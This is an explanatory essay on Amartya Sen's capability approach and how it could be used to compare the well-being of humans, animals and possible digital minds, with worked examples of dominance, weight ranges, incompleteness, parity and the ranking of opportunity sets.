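# Comparing capability sets between humans and very different minds

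## What is a capability set, and why compare humans with other minds?

The capability approach is a way of judging how well off someone is by what that person is able to do and be. Amartya Sen, an Indian economist and philosopher, introduced it in a 1979 lecture and developed it through the 1980s. It is mainly used to study poverty and development. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*, the United Nations Development Programme has used it as a broader alternative to growth in national income.

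The approach competes with two older measures of advantage. One counts what people own or earn, and the other measures how satisfied they are or how far they get what they want. In his Cambridge lectures *The Standard of Living*, Sen (1985) argued against both. He imagined two poor people, A and B. A earns more and eats more than B, but is worse nourished because of a faster metabolism and a parasitic disease. It would be odd to say that A has a higher standard of living, even though A is richer. Against measuring satisfaction, Sen pointed to people who have come to terms with hardship. Someone who is poor, overworked and ill is not doing well merely because religion or propaganda has taught them to be content.

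Sen was writing about people. The question here is how well his method works for comparing a human with an animal or a digital mind, meaning a possible computer system with its own experiences or interests.

### Functionings, capability sets and conversion factors

A functioning is something a being does or is that matters to how its life goes, such as being nourished, having shelter or having company. It differs from the goods that help bring it about, as cycling to work differs from owning a bicycle. Each kind of functioning is a dimension on which a being can have more or less.

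Suppose that Anna and Ben live in the same town on the same income. Anna walks, while Ben uses a wheelchair and the town's buses have no ramps. We can score their possible lives from 0 to 10 on moving about, nourishment and company, in that order, using invented numbers. Anna can afford a life of (8, 7, 6), in which she gets around easily, eats well and sees friends fairly often. Ben can't reach (8, 7, 6) on his income. If he pays for taxis, he gets around as easily as Anna but has to save on food and evenings out, which gives (8, 4, 5). If he stays at home most days, he can eat properly, which gives (3, 7, 3).

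An achieved life is a list of *n* scores, x = (x₁, x₂, …, xₙ), one for each dimension. A being's capability set contains every list it could achieve, only one of which describes the life it lives. Ben's set includes (8, 4, 5) and (3, 7, 3) but not (8, 7, 6).

A conversion factor is anything that affects how much functioning a being gets from given resources. If r is a bundle of goods that a person can afford and f is a way that person can use it, the resulting life is x = f(r). The person's capability set contains every x that some affordable r and some feasible f would yield. Anna and Ben can afford the same bundles but differ in how they can use them. Part of the difference comes from Ben's body and part from the buses, so a ramp would enlarge his set without raising his income. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists bodily differences, the local environment (climate, pollution)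 and social conditions such as public services among the influences on conversion. It also notes that tailored help may not fully make up for some disadvantages, such as blindness.

A being lives only one of the lives in its capability set. Sen thought an assessment should look mostly at the life achieved, but also give some value to the options a person has and does not take. He compared two people who are equally undernourished, one because she is very poor and the other because he is keeping a religious fast. They have the same score for nourishment, but only he could choose to eat.

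A capability set consists of the things a being can do and be that matter to its own life. AI developers use "capability" differently, to mean how well a system performs tasks, which they measure with benchmarks.

### Sen's two questions

Sen divided any evaluation into two questions: which things have value, and how valuable is each? His rough test for the first was that something is an object of value if more of it raises the standard of living while everything else stays the same. In his view, nourishment passes this test but income fails, because extra money that changed nothing in how a person lived would not improve their life.

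Answering the first question is enough to rank some lives. A life with more on one dimension and no less on any other is better, which Sen called dominance. Anna's (8, 7, 6) is therefore better than either of Ben's options, no matter how important anyone thinks food is relative to friends.

Sen noted in a footnote that the method gets into real difficulty if something is good in some cases and bad in others. He expected this problem to arise mostly with means and less with functionings. That seems reasonable for humans, but it is a less safe assumption across species. Company is good for a person or a sheep, but a solitary hunter such as a tiger may do better with less of it, in which case more company can't be counted as better for every species.

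The second question arises when one life is ahead of another on one dimension and behind on a different one, as with Ben's two options. With a single dimension, the higher score would settle the matter. With several, someone who wants an overall verdict needs an index, a rule that turns achievements on several dimensions into one ranking or number. The most familiar kind multiplies each score by a weight, which fixes how much a unit on one dimension counts against a unit on another, and adds up the results. If all three dimensions weigh the same, Ben's taxi life scores 8 + 4 + 5 = 17 and his stay-at-home life 3 + 7 + 3 = 13. If nourishment counts three times as much as each of the others, the same scores give totals of 25 and 27, and the stay-at-home life ranks higher.

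A precise index can also be misleading. Sen compared China and India in the early 1980s, when World Bank figures showed output per head growing since 1960 at 5.0 per cent a year in China and 1.3 per cent in India. Projected back from 1982 levels, those rates imply that India was far ahead of China in 1960, but the economist Simon Kuznets had put China about 20 per cent ahead at around that time. The separate dimensions were more informative. Life expectancy was sixty-seven years in China and fifty-five in India, and literacy was over two-thirds in China and about a third in India. But China had suffered a major famine in 1959–61 and gave its citizens less access to news. Sen asked, "Why must we reject being vaguely right in favour of being precisely wrong?" and judged China clearly ahead on many of the more important functionings without combining the dimensions into one figure.

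### Why compare across kinds of mind?

It is harder to do without a single number when someone has to divide a resource. A government that splits a river's water between farms and a wetland is already choosing between humans and animals, even if it doesn't think of the choice that way. Digital minds, if they ever exist, would add a very different kind of claimant.

Shulman and Bostrom state that worry most fully in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020). They expect the hardware for a digital mind to become much cheaper to run than a human body is to feed and house. If the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, they argue, there is a powerful case for favouring the digital minds when energy is scarce. They apply the point to a universal basic income. Because software is easy to copy, a digital population with an equal claim could grow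 fast enough to exhaust the budget. An equal stipend would then fall below what a human needs to survive. If stipends were instead allocated by benefit, they would go to whoever lives most cheaply, because the money that would sustain a human for a day would sustain a digital mind for a year.

This is again a difference in conversion factors, larger than any between two humans. The calculation also depends on a comparison of how good a year of life is for each mind, which it does not provide. Shulman and Bostrom count quality-adjusted years of life for a *humanlike* digital mind, and for such a mind the adjustment may be manageable. But they also expect some digital minds to differ from one another more than a human mind differs from a cat's. For those minds, we would have to make the comparison before deciding whose year to buy.

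Older measures, such as resources and satisfied desire, have trouble comparing very different minds. Equal resources can't be the standard when one claimant runs on bread and the other on electricity. Satisfied desire seems more promising because it could apply to both, but Shulman and Bostrom point out that engineers could give a digital mind desires that are trivially easy to meet, such as a wish that there be at least fourteen stars. By this measure, such a mind would be doing very well. Sen's objection that poor people's contentment can hide deprivation seems to apply here, but only up to a point. He argued in part that downtrodden people would value more than they dare to want if they could reflect without fear. A mind designed to care about the stars may have no suppressed wish for anything else, so a critic who calls its life thin needs another reason.

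Functionings avoid some of this because they are facts about the life someone leads. Shulman and Bostrom also consider theories of this kind, which they call objective lists (knowledge, friendship, achievement and so on), and argue that digital minds could outdo humans on many items. For example, a machine might keep up more and deeper friendships for far longer than a person can. Each such claim covers only one dimension. Concluding that the machine is better off overall still requires an answer to Sen's second question, and Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that such lists vary a good deal in how they weight their items.

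### How likely are digital minds?

Nobody knows whether any AI system has welfare. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) cites an assessment in which neuroscientists, philosophers and AI researchers checked the AI architectures of the time against scientific theories of consciousness. They found no strong candidate for consciousness but thought future systems could meet the criteria.

The most detailed forecasts come from *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), for which Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including specialists in digital minds, AI researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters. The median respondent gave a 90% probability that digital minds are possible in principle. The median probabilities that they would exist were 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who already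 took the idea seriously, and they advise against relying on the exact numbers.

Their definition is narrower than the one used here, since it requires subjective experience. They also told respondents to count only minds with a capacity for welfare at least roughly as high as a typical human's. Respondents therefore needed some view of how a machine's capacity for welfare compares with a person's, which is the comparison at issue here, before they could put a probability on any date. Respondents with different views were forecasting different events.

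Other surveys are hard to reconcile with this one. A larger survey of 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the US public, which *The Sentience Readiness Index* also cites, found median estimates of 25–30% for AI with subjective experience by 2034. Caviola and Saad add that both groups gave a 50% chance by 2050. Yet when Caviola and Ali Ladak asked 1,202 people in the United States whether future AI could ever become conscious, 45% considered it impossible and 23% possible, according to Down To Earth's *Why AI consciousness could become the next great societal divide*. Unless the samples were very different, the form of the question must explain much of the difference. Asking for a probability, for instance, lets people register a small chance. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (Khadangi, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Colombatto and Fleming in which most participants gave at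 least some probability that ChatGPT was conscious.

If digital minds are created, there may be many of them. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses likely consumer demand for AI products with minds and the likely supply of computing power to gauge how many there could be. It concludes that large numbers are likely in the coming decades, though the size of the population remains very uncertain.

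### An account built for humans

Sen built his account for humans, and in these lectures he did not extend it to anything else. His examples are pensioners, miners, and rural Indian girls who eat worse than their brothers. One of his favourite functionings, which he took from Adam Smith, is being able to appear in public without shame, which presupposes a public and a sense of shame. He also thinks the people concerned should use public reasoning and democratic procedures to decide which functionings matter. A cow cannot take part in that, and it is an open question whether a digital mind could.

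An animal's body makes it clear whose life is being assessed, but with software even that is uncertain. Khadangi points out that behind the "I" of a chatbot there may be model weights, short-lived processes, stored memories and several separate calls to a model, and that philosophers disagree about which of these, if any, could be a subject of experience. Khadangi's own theory of what makes a subject is a conjecture, but this problem does not depend on it. A capability set cannot be scored until someone decides which subject to assess, because a single conversation's options end within hours, while the underlying model's may extend over years and across thousands of copies.

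Suppose these questions were settled and we could specify a capability set for a human and for some other being. We could then compare the two sets in three ways. The first, dominance, uses no weights and ranks one set above another only if it is better on at least one dimension and worse on none. The second, an incomplete ranking, can rank more pairs by using a range of weights. It places one life above another when that life ranks higher under every set of weights in the range, and leaves the remaining pairs unranked. The third uses a single set of weights to produce a complete ranking, but whoever chooses those weights must defend them to, or on behalf of, beings who may share few of the dimensions. The philosophers Bob Fischer and Jeff Sebo have examined a version of this task, the comparison of welfare between minds made of different materials.

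## How much can be ranked without agreeing on weights?

Dominance requires the least agreement of the three methods, because people only have to settle which dimensions matter. Sen called the resulting ranking the "dominance partial ordering" in his Cambridge lectures. In symbols, x dominates y when xᵢ ≥ yᵢ on every dimension i and xᵢ > yᵢ on at least one.

Economists already reasoned this way about whole societies. Under the Pareto principle, one state of affairs is better than another if someone has more utility in it and nobody has less. Sen accepted this reasoning and objected only to the principle's treating utilities as the sole things of value. The reliability of a dominance ranking therefore depends on its list of dimensions, which matters a great deal when we apply the method to other species. If the list omits something important to bats, one bat's life can be ahead of another's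 on every listed dimension and still be worse.

Sen thought it "very unlikely" that dominance would settle every comparison we want to make, since it can't rank pairs like Ben's two options, where each life is better in some respect. He expected the method to work best for large contrasts, such as between the living conditions of the very rich and the very poor, or across a period in which a society improves in every respect.

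Dominance can usually rank fewer pairs of lives as the number of dimensions grows. If scores on different dimensions were unrelated and never tied, the chance that one of two randomly chosen lives dominates the other would be 2 × (1/2)ⁿ for n dimensions. That is one pair in four with three dimensions, and one in 512 with ten, the length of the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of central capabilities. The true proportion should be higher, because real scores tend to rise and fall together. People with more money, for example, usually also eat better and live longer. But an extra dimension can never rank a pair that dominance had left unranked, because each life is still better than the other on at least one of the existing dimensions. *A Poset-Generalizability Method for Human Development Indicators* (Comim, 2021) applies partial orderings to United Nations data on countries and notes that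 adding one attribute can greatly increase the number of incomparable pairs.

### Ruling out extreme weights

Sen pointed out that anyone who lists a dimension as valuable has already given it a positive weight of unspecified size. Dominance ranks x above y only when every set of positive weights would do the same. If y is ahead of x on even one dimension, someone could put nearly all the weight there and rank y first. To rank more pairs, we have to exclude such extreme weights. Sen thought it sensible to limit the weights to ranges, possibly quite wide ones, instead of choosing exact numbers.

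The intersection approach turns this into a rule. Let W be the set of admissible weights. Life x ranks above life y when

w₁(x₁ − y₁) + w₂(x₂ − y₂) + … + wₙ(xₙ − yₙ) > 0

for every list of weights (w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) in W. Each list of weights yields its own complete ranking, and the rule keeps only what all those rankings have in common, which is where the name comes from.

Bellanca and Biggeri (2013), in *Capabilities and Human Dilemmas*, quote an example from Sen's *Inequality Reexamined* (1992). Suppose people disagree about how much a unit of one good thing is worth relative to a unit of another, and their answers are a half, a third, a quarter and a fifth. They implicitly agree that it is worth between a fifth and a half as much. So they must all prefer one unit of the first and two of the second to two of the first and one of the second, although neither combination dominates the other.

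The same method works with three dimensions. Anna and Ben have two neighbours, Carla and Dev, whom we can again score on moving about, nourishment and company. Carla's life is x = (6, 4, 5) and Dev's is y = (4, 5, 4). The differences, x − y, are (2, −1, 1). Dev is ahead on nourishment, so dominance doesn't rank the pair. If the weights must sum to one and each must be at least 0.25, infinitely many lists of weights qualify, but we need to check only the three extreme ones, each of which gives 0.5 to one dimension and 0.25 to the others.

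| Weights on moving about, nourishment, company | Carla's lead over Dev |
|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.0 − 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.0 |
| 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.25 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 |

Carla is ahead in all three cases, so she ranks above Dev. Every other admissible list is a weighted average of these three. Because the formula is linear in the weights, Carla's lead under any such list is the same weighted average of her three leads (1.0, 0.25 and 0.75), so it is always positive. For an index that isn't linear in its weights, checking only these three lists may not be enough.

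Carla stays ahead as long as the minimum weight, m, is above 0.2. The worst case for her puts as much weight as possible, 1 − 2m, on nourishment and m on each of the other two. Her lead is then 2m − (1 − 2m) + m = 5m − 1. When m is exactly 0.2, the weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) produce a tie.

With n dimensions, each given a weight of at least m, the smallest lead is mS + (1 − nm)L, where S is the sum of the differences and L is the lowest of them. Ben's taxi life and his stay-at-home life differ by (5, −3, 2), so the smallest lead of the taxi life is 4m − 3(1 − 3m) = 13m − 3. The taxi life therefore ranks higher whenever each dimension gets more than 3/13 of the weight, or about 0.23. The earlier weights that put the stay-at-home life first gave moving about and company only 0.2 each, because nourishment got three times as much as either.

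Someone has to choose the range of weights, so a minimum of 0.25 is open to the criticism that it is as arbitrary as an exact set of weights. One remedy is to publish the break-even value. If readers know that Carla ranks first as long as every dimension gets at least a fifth of the weight, they can judge whether smaller weights would be reasonable.

Publishing it doesn't solve the problem of units. If someone scored nourishment out of 100 instead of 10, Dev's lead on it would be ten times larger, and a minimum weight of 0.25 would no longer mean the same thing. For two people, we can agree on units and apply them to both. It is much less clear what would make a hen's score of 5 for company represent the same amount as a person's 5.

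### From no comparability to full comparability

Sen had developed the underlying idea fifteen years before the lectures, for the problem of adding up different people's welfare. In *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability* (1970), he observed that economists had concentrated on two extreme cases, assuming either that people's welfare was fully comparable, as Alfred Marshall did, or that it could not be compared at all.

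Sen used the burning of Rome to show that we can sometimes say total welfare fell without knowing the exact rate of exchange between different people's welfare. Nero enjoyed the fire and the other Romans suffered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Nero gained 10 units on his own scale and 100,000 citizens each lost 1 unit on theirs. The total fell unless a unit of Nero's welfare counts for at least 10,000 units of a citizen's. We can reject any rate that high without knowing the correct one, so we can conclude that the total fell.

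The weights here apply to people instead of dimensions, but the mathematics is the same. If all positive weights are admissible, the ranking reduces to the Pareto principle. If only one set of weights is admissible, the ranking is complete. Partial comparability covers the cases in between, and it extends naturally to other species, though Sen did not make that extension. For example, someone who doesn't know how to convert a hen's welfare into a human's may still be confident that the suffering of a million hens outweighs a slightly cheaper breakfast for one human.

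Sen set out the mathematics in *Aggregation Quasi-Orderings* (1970), a chapter of his book *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*. A quasi-ordering is a consistent ranking that may be incomplete. According to Bellanca and Biggeri, he showed that the ranking usually becomes complete well before the weights are narrowed down to a single set. We can see this by adding a third neighbour, Elif, whose life is (3, 7, 2).

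| Pair | Differences | The first ranks higher once every weight exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Carla and Dev | (2, −1, 1) | 0.20 |
| Carla and Elif | (3, −3, 3) | 0.25 |
| Dev and Elif | (1, −2, 2) | 0.29 |

With a minimum weight of 0.3, we can therefore rank all three, with Carla first and Elif last. Nourishment's weight could still be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.4. The weights become unique only when the minimum reaches one third.

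If there are finitely many lives and no two tie under the exact weights that the range is narrowing towards, the ranking is complete once the range is narrow enough, because a small enough change in the weights doesn't reverse the order of any pair. This fails if two different lives tie exactly, since weights on either side of the exact ones may favour different lives. It can also fail with infinitely many lives, because some pairs may be arbitrarily close to a tie.

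Narrowing the range of weights never overturns an earlier ranking. If Carla ranks above Dev under every list of weights in a wide range, she also does so under every list in a smaller range inside it. Someone comparing humans with animals could therefore start with a very wide range, keep the resulting rankings, and add to them as better evidence narrows the range. They would have to withdraw a ranking only if the original range had excluded weights that turned out to be reasonable.

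Economists have since extended this reasoning beyond linear weights. In *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness*, Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026) build on a multi-utility representation, in which one option ranks at least as high as another when every function in a family ranks it at least as high. They have in mind problems such as pandemics and global environmental policy, where people differ over how much weight to give to inequality. One of their axioms is the Pigou–Dalton principle, which favours transfers from better-off to worse-off people as long as the two don't change places. People who accept this principle can still disagree about how large a loss in the total they would tolerate for more equality.

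*Normative Choices in Measurement Design*, a chapter on measuring poverty, quotes the philosophers Jonathan Wolff and Avner De-Shalit, who argued that governments need an overall assessment of disadvantage to allocate budgets, so an index "seems inescapable". Sen thought that many important decisions need only a partial ranking. In *Reason and Justice* (2016), he pointed out that Adam Smith and Mary Wollstonecraft could both condemn slavery while probably disagreeing about how large a role markets should have after abolition. The overlap between their overall views was enough to rank abolition above slavery.

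### Tentative and assertive incompleteness

So far, "unranked" has meant only that different admissible weights rank the capability sets differently. This may be because the evaluator has not finished thinking, or because there is no further answer to find. Sen called the first case tentative incompleteness and the second assertive incompleteness.

Sen illustrated the second with a man named Ashraf, who can stop one of two terrorist attacks but not both. One would destroy the ancient city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and the other would kill a thousand people elsewhere. Ashraf thinks as hard as he can and concludes that neither outcome is at least as good as the other. Sen insisted that this can be a reasoned conclusion. He had defended such gaps in a ranking more bluntly in his 1985 lectures: "There is no great failure in the inability to babble." Ashraf can still rank many other pairs.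 For example, he would let Nineveh be destroyed to save the whole of Syria.

Sen argued that every question about the pair in Ashraf's case has a definite answer. "Saving Nineveh is at least as good as saving the thousand people" is false, and so is the reverse. Someone who thinks one of the two statements must be true is adding a requirement that all rankings be complete, and Sen asked what reason there is to accept it. He would not accept as a reason that completeness makes decisions easier, because that assumes what the critic has to show. How Ashraf should choose is a separate problem.

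Sen also denied that the lack of a common unit is what makes things hard to rank. Someone who loves bananas and hates apples has no trouble choosing between them. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), he gave a less trivial example. A medical operation and a holiday abroad have little in common, but a sick person may easily see which matters more to her. So the lack of a common unit does not by itself make a human life and an octopus's life unrankable. A comfortable human life could still rank above that of an octopus in constant pain.

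Tentative incompleteness is different because more information or thought could remove it. We may be unable to rank two hens' lives because nobody has yet studied how much hens value dust-bathing, and an experiment could fill that gap. Later findings can complete a partial ranking without overturning it only if the ranking is consistent. Sen (2018), in *The importance of incompleteness*, credits the economist Kotaro Suzumura with a suitable consistency condition that is weaker than full transitivity. It rules out any chain of options in which each is at least as good as the next but the last is strictly better than the first. Suzumura proved that a ranking can be extended to a complete ordering exactly when it meets this condition.

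Some gaps don't fit either description neatly. In his 2016 lecture Sen noted that missing information may be "unbridgeable in practice". For example, there might be a fact about how good a bat's life is for the bat that no feasible research could uncover. The ranking would then be permanently incomplete, as in Ashraf's case, but for a different reason. And if we can't tell whether a digital mind has any welfare, we are missing information about it, which isn't evidence that its life and a human's can't be ranked.

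Bellanca and Biggeri think Sen still makes incompleteness look too comfortable. In their view, it arises mainly because people judge options from conflicting points of view that don't combine into one judgement, and better information would not resolve it. They also argue that some unranked choices are dilemmas that threaten a person's sense of who they are, which a word like "acceptable" does not convey. This describes well what Ashraf might go through. It gives us no reason to think he has overlooked a ranking.

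### Parity and vagueness

The small-improvement argument is meant to show that two lives can be permanently unranked without being equal. Gray's lecture slides, *Optimization and Maximization*, use three options: saving a human life, winning a sum of money and winning a slightly larger sum. Suppose someone judges that saving the life is neither better nor worse than winning the smaller sum. If the two were equal, the larger sum would be better than saving the life, since it is better than the smaller one. But the person may reasonably judge that the larger sum is not better than saving the life, in which case the first two options were not equal.

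The philosopher Ruth Chang made this argument with a cup of coffee and a cup of tea in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002). If neither tastes better, making the tea slightly more fragrant does not necessarily make it better than the coffee. She concluded that "better", "worse" and "equally good" do not cover all the ways two things can compare, and proposed a fourth relation, which she called parity.

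The small-improvement argument cannot establish parity by itself, because the coffee and the tea might be incomparable, so Chang added a second argument. Mozart was clearly more creative than a very bad painter, so the two are comparable. A long series of painters, each slightly more creative than the last, could lead from the bad painter to Michelangelo. Chang thought it implausible that one small improvement could turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. If none can, Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too, and since neither is more creative and they aren't equally creative, they must be on a par. An opponent can reply that many small steps often add up to a change that no single step seems to make, as when a man goes bald one hair at a time.

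The intersection approach produces the small-improvement pattern automatically. If the minimum weight in the comparison of Carla and Dev is lowered to 0.1, Carla's lead runs from −0.5 to 1.6, depending on the weights, so the pair is unranked. If Dev then gains 0.1 on every dimension, his new life dominates his old one, but Carla's lead still runs from −0.6 to 1.5, so the two remain unranked. Dev would need to gain more than 1.6 on every dimension to rank above her.

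This leaves open which account of unranked pairs is right. A supporter of parity can treat each admissible set of weights as a preference that a reasonable person may have, as the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz has proposed. Two lives are then on a par if it is reasonable to prefer either one. Someone who thinks the incompleteness is tentative can treat the same sets of weights as candidates for the correct set.

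The philosopher John Broome offered another interpretation in *Is Incommensurability Vagueness?* (1997). He thinks "better than" can be vague in the same way as "bald", since some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald. On this account, each set of weights is one way of making "better" precise. Each precise version ranks any two lives or makes them equal, so it is true that Carla's life is better than Dev's, worse or equally good, but there is no definite answer as to which. Sen's account of Ashraf is incompatible with this because Sen holds that both "at least as good" statements are definitely false.

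Broome's argument concerns the edges of the unranked zone. He asked whether Salisbury Cathedral is more impressive than Stonehenge. A series of churches could run from one that is clearly more impressive than Stonehenge to one that is clearly less so, with some in the middle that we can't rank against it. If these are definitely incomparable with Stonehenge and the upper edge of the group is blurred, then for a church at that edge, it is false that Stonehenge is more impressive, but not false that the church is. Under Broome's "collapsing principle", when one of two such statements is false and the second isn't, the second is true. The church would then be more impressive, so the edge could not be blurred. A sharp edge hardly seems plausible, so Broome concludes that the whole zone is vague.

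The collapsing principle is open to doubt. Take two pigeons whose lives are alike, except that the first is slightly better at sensing magnetic fields. Suppose it is vague whether this ability counts as a functioning. It is false that the second pigeon has the better life, and not false that the first does. The collapsing principle then implies that the first pigeon's life is better, but that seems too strong if the extra ability may count for nothing. If cases like this are possible, Broome's argument does not rule out definite incomparability with vague boundaries. Many comparisons may still be vague, especially when the list of functionings is unsettled.

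The small-improvement pattern can also arise when someone can't detect small differences. Bellanca and Biggeri describe touching three burners on a stove. Neighbouring burners feel equally warm, but the third feels warmer than the first. They take this to show that the middle burner is not comparable with the others. A thermometer would rank all three, however, so the case is better evidence that touch is imprecise than that the burners can't be compared. Likewise, someone who can't tell whether a small improvement makes one life better than another may be missing a real difference. This is a particular problem when comparing a human with an octopus, because we know so little about what makes an octopus's life go well that we would often miss a small improvement even if the two lives had an exact order.

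## How are sets of options compared, rather than single lives?

Carla and Dev each had a single life to compare, but a capability set contains many. Someone who could rank every life would still have to decide how to rank the sets. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, gives the example of Jill, a new graduate who becomes a civil engineer, the job she likes best. She may have picked it from a wide range of careers, or it may have been the only one open to her. She lives the same life either way, but her capability set is different in each case.

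Fayard, Mazri and Tsoukiàs (2021), in *Is the Capability Approach a useful tool for decision aiding*, note that researchers generally use the capability approach to evaluate the lives people actually lead, not the sets of lives they could achieve. One likely reason is that a survey can record how someone lives more easily than the lives they turned down.

It can also be hard to say what is in the set. Pattanaik and Xu (2024), in *Multidimensional Well-Being, Deprivation and Inequality*, think it unrealistic to treat people as free to pick any life from a fixed set, because the outcome often also depends on what others do. Anna can see her friends only if they want to see her. This is even more true of a farm animal, since the farmer decides whether the gate is open.

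### Set inclusion

The most cautious rule is set inclusion, under which one set is at least as good as another if it contains every life in the other. Suppose anyone who can achieve a life can also achieve any life with lower scores, for instance by eating less. Anna's set then contains both of Ben's options, because (8, 7, 6) dominates them, so it ranks above his. This comparison doesn't require weights or any view about which life either of them would choose.

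The drawback of ranking sets by inclusion is what Foster calls "severe incompleteness". Five options can form 31 non-empty sets, which make 465 pairs. Inclusion ranks only the 180 pairs (39 per cent) in which one set contains the other. It can't even rank a set containing only an excellent life above a set containing only a terrible one.

Comparing sets by inclusion also works only if extra options do no harm. Foster points out that this depends on who chooses. If a mortal enemy picked from your options, a longer list could only hurt you. He was writing about people, but the assumption is even less safe for animals. Chocolate is poisonous to dogs, but many will eat it if they can, so adding it to a dog's options may well make the dog worse off.

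### Why three axioms lead to counting

A simpler rule is to count. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that counting follows from three axioms about how much freedom a set offers:

1. Any two sets with only one option each offer the same freedom, since neither leaves a choice.
2. Two options offer more freedom than either one alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets, or removing a shared option from both, doesn't change how they rank.

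Suppose the options are ways of getting to work. By the first axiom, walking alone ranks equally with cycling alone. By the third axiom, we can add the bus to both without changing this, so {walk, bus} ranks equally with {cycle, bus}. The bus alone also ranks equally with a taxi alone, so if we add cycling to both, {cycle, bus} ranks equally with {cycle, taxi}. So {walk, bus} ranks equally with {cycle, taxi}, although the two sets have no option in common. More swaps of this kind show that any two sets of the same size rank equally.

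The second axiom ranks {walk, bus} above {walk}, and therefore above every other single option. If we add cycling to both sets, {walk, bus, cycle} ranks above {walk, cycle}, so any three options rank above any two. The same step works for larger sets, so only the number of options affects the ranking. Pattanaik and Xu themselves called this a "naive principle".

Foster weakened the axioms one at a time to find out which was responsible for the counting result. If we assume only that adding a second option never reduces freedom, the only possible rankings are counting the options and treating all sets as equal. If we also limit the third axiom to adding options, not removing them, we can count options up to some ceiling and ignore any beyond it. The decisive assumption is therefore that all single-option sets offer the same freedom.

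Sen rejected the assumption that two sets with the same number of options offer equal freedom. He compared being able to walk home normally but not hop on one leg with being able to hop but not walk. He argued that it would be absurd to say that someone who wants to walk is equally free in both cases. Foster adapts another of Sen's examples, in which counting gives the same rank to three options described as "great", "terrific" and "wonderful" and three described as "bad", "awful" and "dismal".

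Peter Jones and Robert Sugden proved that the first axiom is inconsistent with counting only options worth having. Suppose that adding an option increases freedom if some reasonable person would prefer it to everything already in the set, and otherwise makes no difference. Every reasonable person would rather walk home than hop. Adding walking to hopping therefore increases freedom, while adding hopping to walking changes nothing. So having both options gives more freedom than hopping alone and the same freedom as walking alone. Walking alone must then give more freedom than hopping alone, which contradicts the first axiom, under which the two are equal.

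Garnett (2016), in *Value neutrality and the ranking of opportunity sets*, argues that liberals who want to stay neutral about what is valuable should still rank sets of options partly by simply counting the options in them. Counting may also appeal to someone comparing species, because they could count a bat's options without judging them by human tastes. But they would still have to decide what counts as a separate option.

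### Near-duplicates and diversity

If the town paints half its buses red and half blue, Anna can choose between a red bus and a blue one. She has one more option, but she has gained almost nothing. Scoring lives more finely also raises the count without changing her life. In whole numbers from zero up, Anna's set contains 9 × 8 × 7 = 504 combinations of scores, counting every combination that is no higher than (8, 7, 6) on any dimension. In half points, it contains 17 × 15 × 13 = 3,315.

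On a continuous scale the number of options is infinite, so we would have to measure the volume of the set. Anna's set has a volume of 8 × 7 × 6 = 336. Ben's set is made up of two overlapping boxes, one for each of his options, and their combined volume is 160 + 63 − 36 = 187. These numbers no longer depend on how finely we divide the scale, but the quality of the lives still counts only insofar as it affects the size of the set.

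Diversity rules compare sets by how much their options differ. One simple measure is the greatest distance between any two options. Ben's taxi life and stay-at-home life differ by (5, −3, 2), so they are √(25 + 9 + 4) ≈ 6.2 apart. Adding (8, 4, 4.9), a near-copy of his taxi life, doesn't change this distance.

But diversity is not always worth having. If we add a life that scores zero on every dimension to Ben's two options, the greatest distance between two options rises to about 10.2, even though he has no reason to want that life. Distances also depend on the units chosen for each dimension, as weighted totals do, so measuring diversity requires weighting the dimensions.

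*On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value* (Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs, 2025) proposes evaluating capability sets using each person's own preferences about how diverse their options are. This makes sense for Ben, who can say whether he'd like more variety, but it would be much harder to find out what an octopus prefers.

### Judging a set by one of its lives

Another approach, which Sen calls elementary evaluation, gives the whole set the value of one life in it, usually either the best one or the one the person chooses. In Sen's fasting example, only the best-life version ranks the person who fasts for religious reasons above the person who is too poor to eat. Neither version explains what Jill gains from having careers open to her that she doesn't want, since civil engineering is both her best option and the one she chooses.

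*Ranking opportunity sets in the space of functionings* offers a variation that ranks a set higher the closer it comes to an ideal combination of functionings. If the ideal is (10, 10, 10), the nearest life in Anna's set is 5.4 away and the nearest in Ben's is 8.1 away, so Anna's set ranks higher. The other lives in each set don't affect the result, so this variation still ranks a set by one of its members.

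It is hard to design an index that reflects more than the best life in each set. Keiding (2018), in *Capabilities and Nontrivial Indices of Health-Related Quality of Life*, proved that any index satisfying four axioms gives each set the value of its best life, calculated with fixed weights. First, the ranking of sets must be complete and continuous. Second, it must place a set above any set lying strictly inside it. Third, mixing equally good sets in the same proportions must give equally good results. Fourth, every set must be as good as the set made up of one of its own lives and the lives with lower scores than that one.

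Assuming that last axiom is close to assuming the conclusion, and Keiding accepts that it may violate the principles behind capabilities. But he reaches the same result when he replaces it with a requirement about combining equally good sets.

His solution is to suppose that people don't yet know what they will want. If Ben is equally likely to end up caring only about moving about or only about nourishment, his taxi life scores 8 in the first case and 4 in the second, an average of 6. His stay-at-home life scores 3 and 7, an average of 5. If he has both options, he can wait and then pick whichever suits him, which gives an average of (8 + 7)/2 = 7.5. The second option is therefore worth having even though he'll live only one of the two lives.

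Foster sets out a version that needs no probabilities. One set ranks at least as high as another if, under every preference the person may turn out to have, its best life is at least as good as the other's. This means comparing the best lives if only one preference is possible, and it is the same as set inclusion if every preference is possible.

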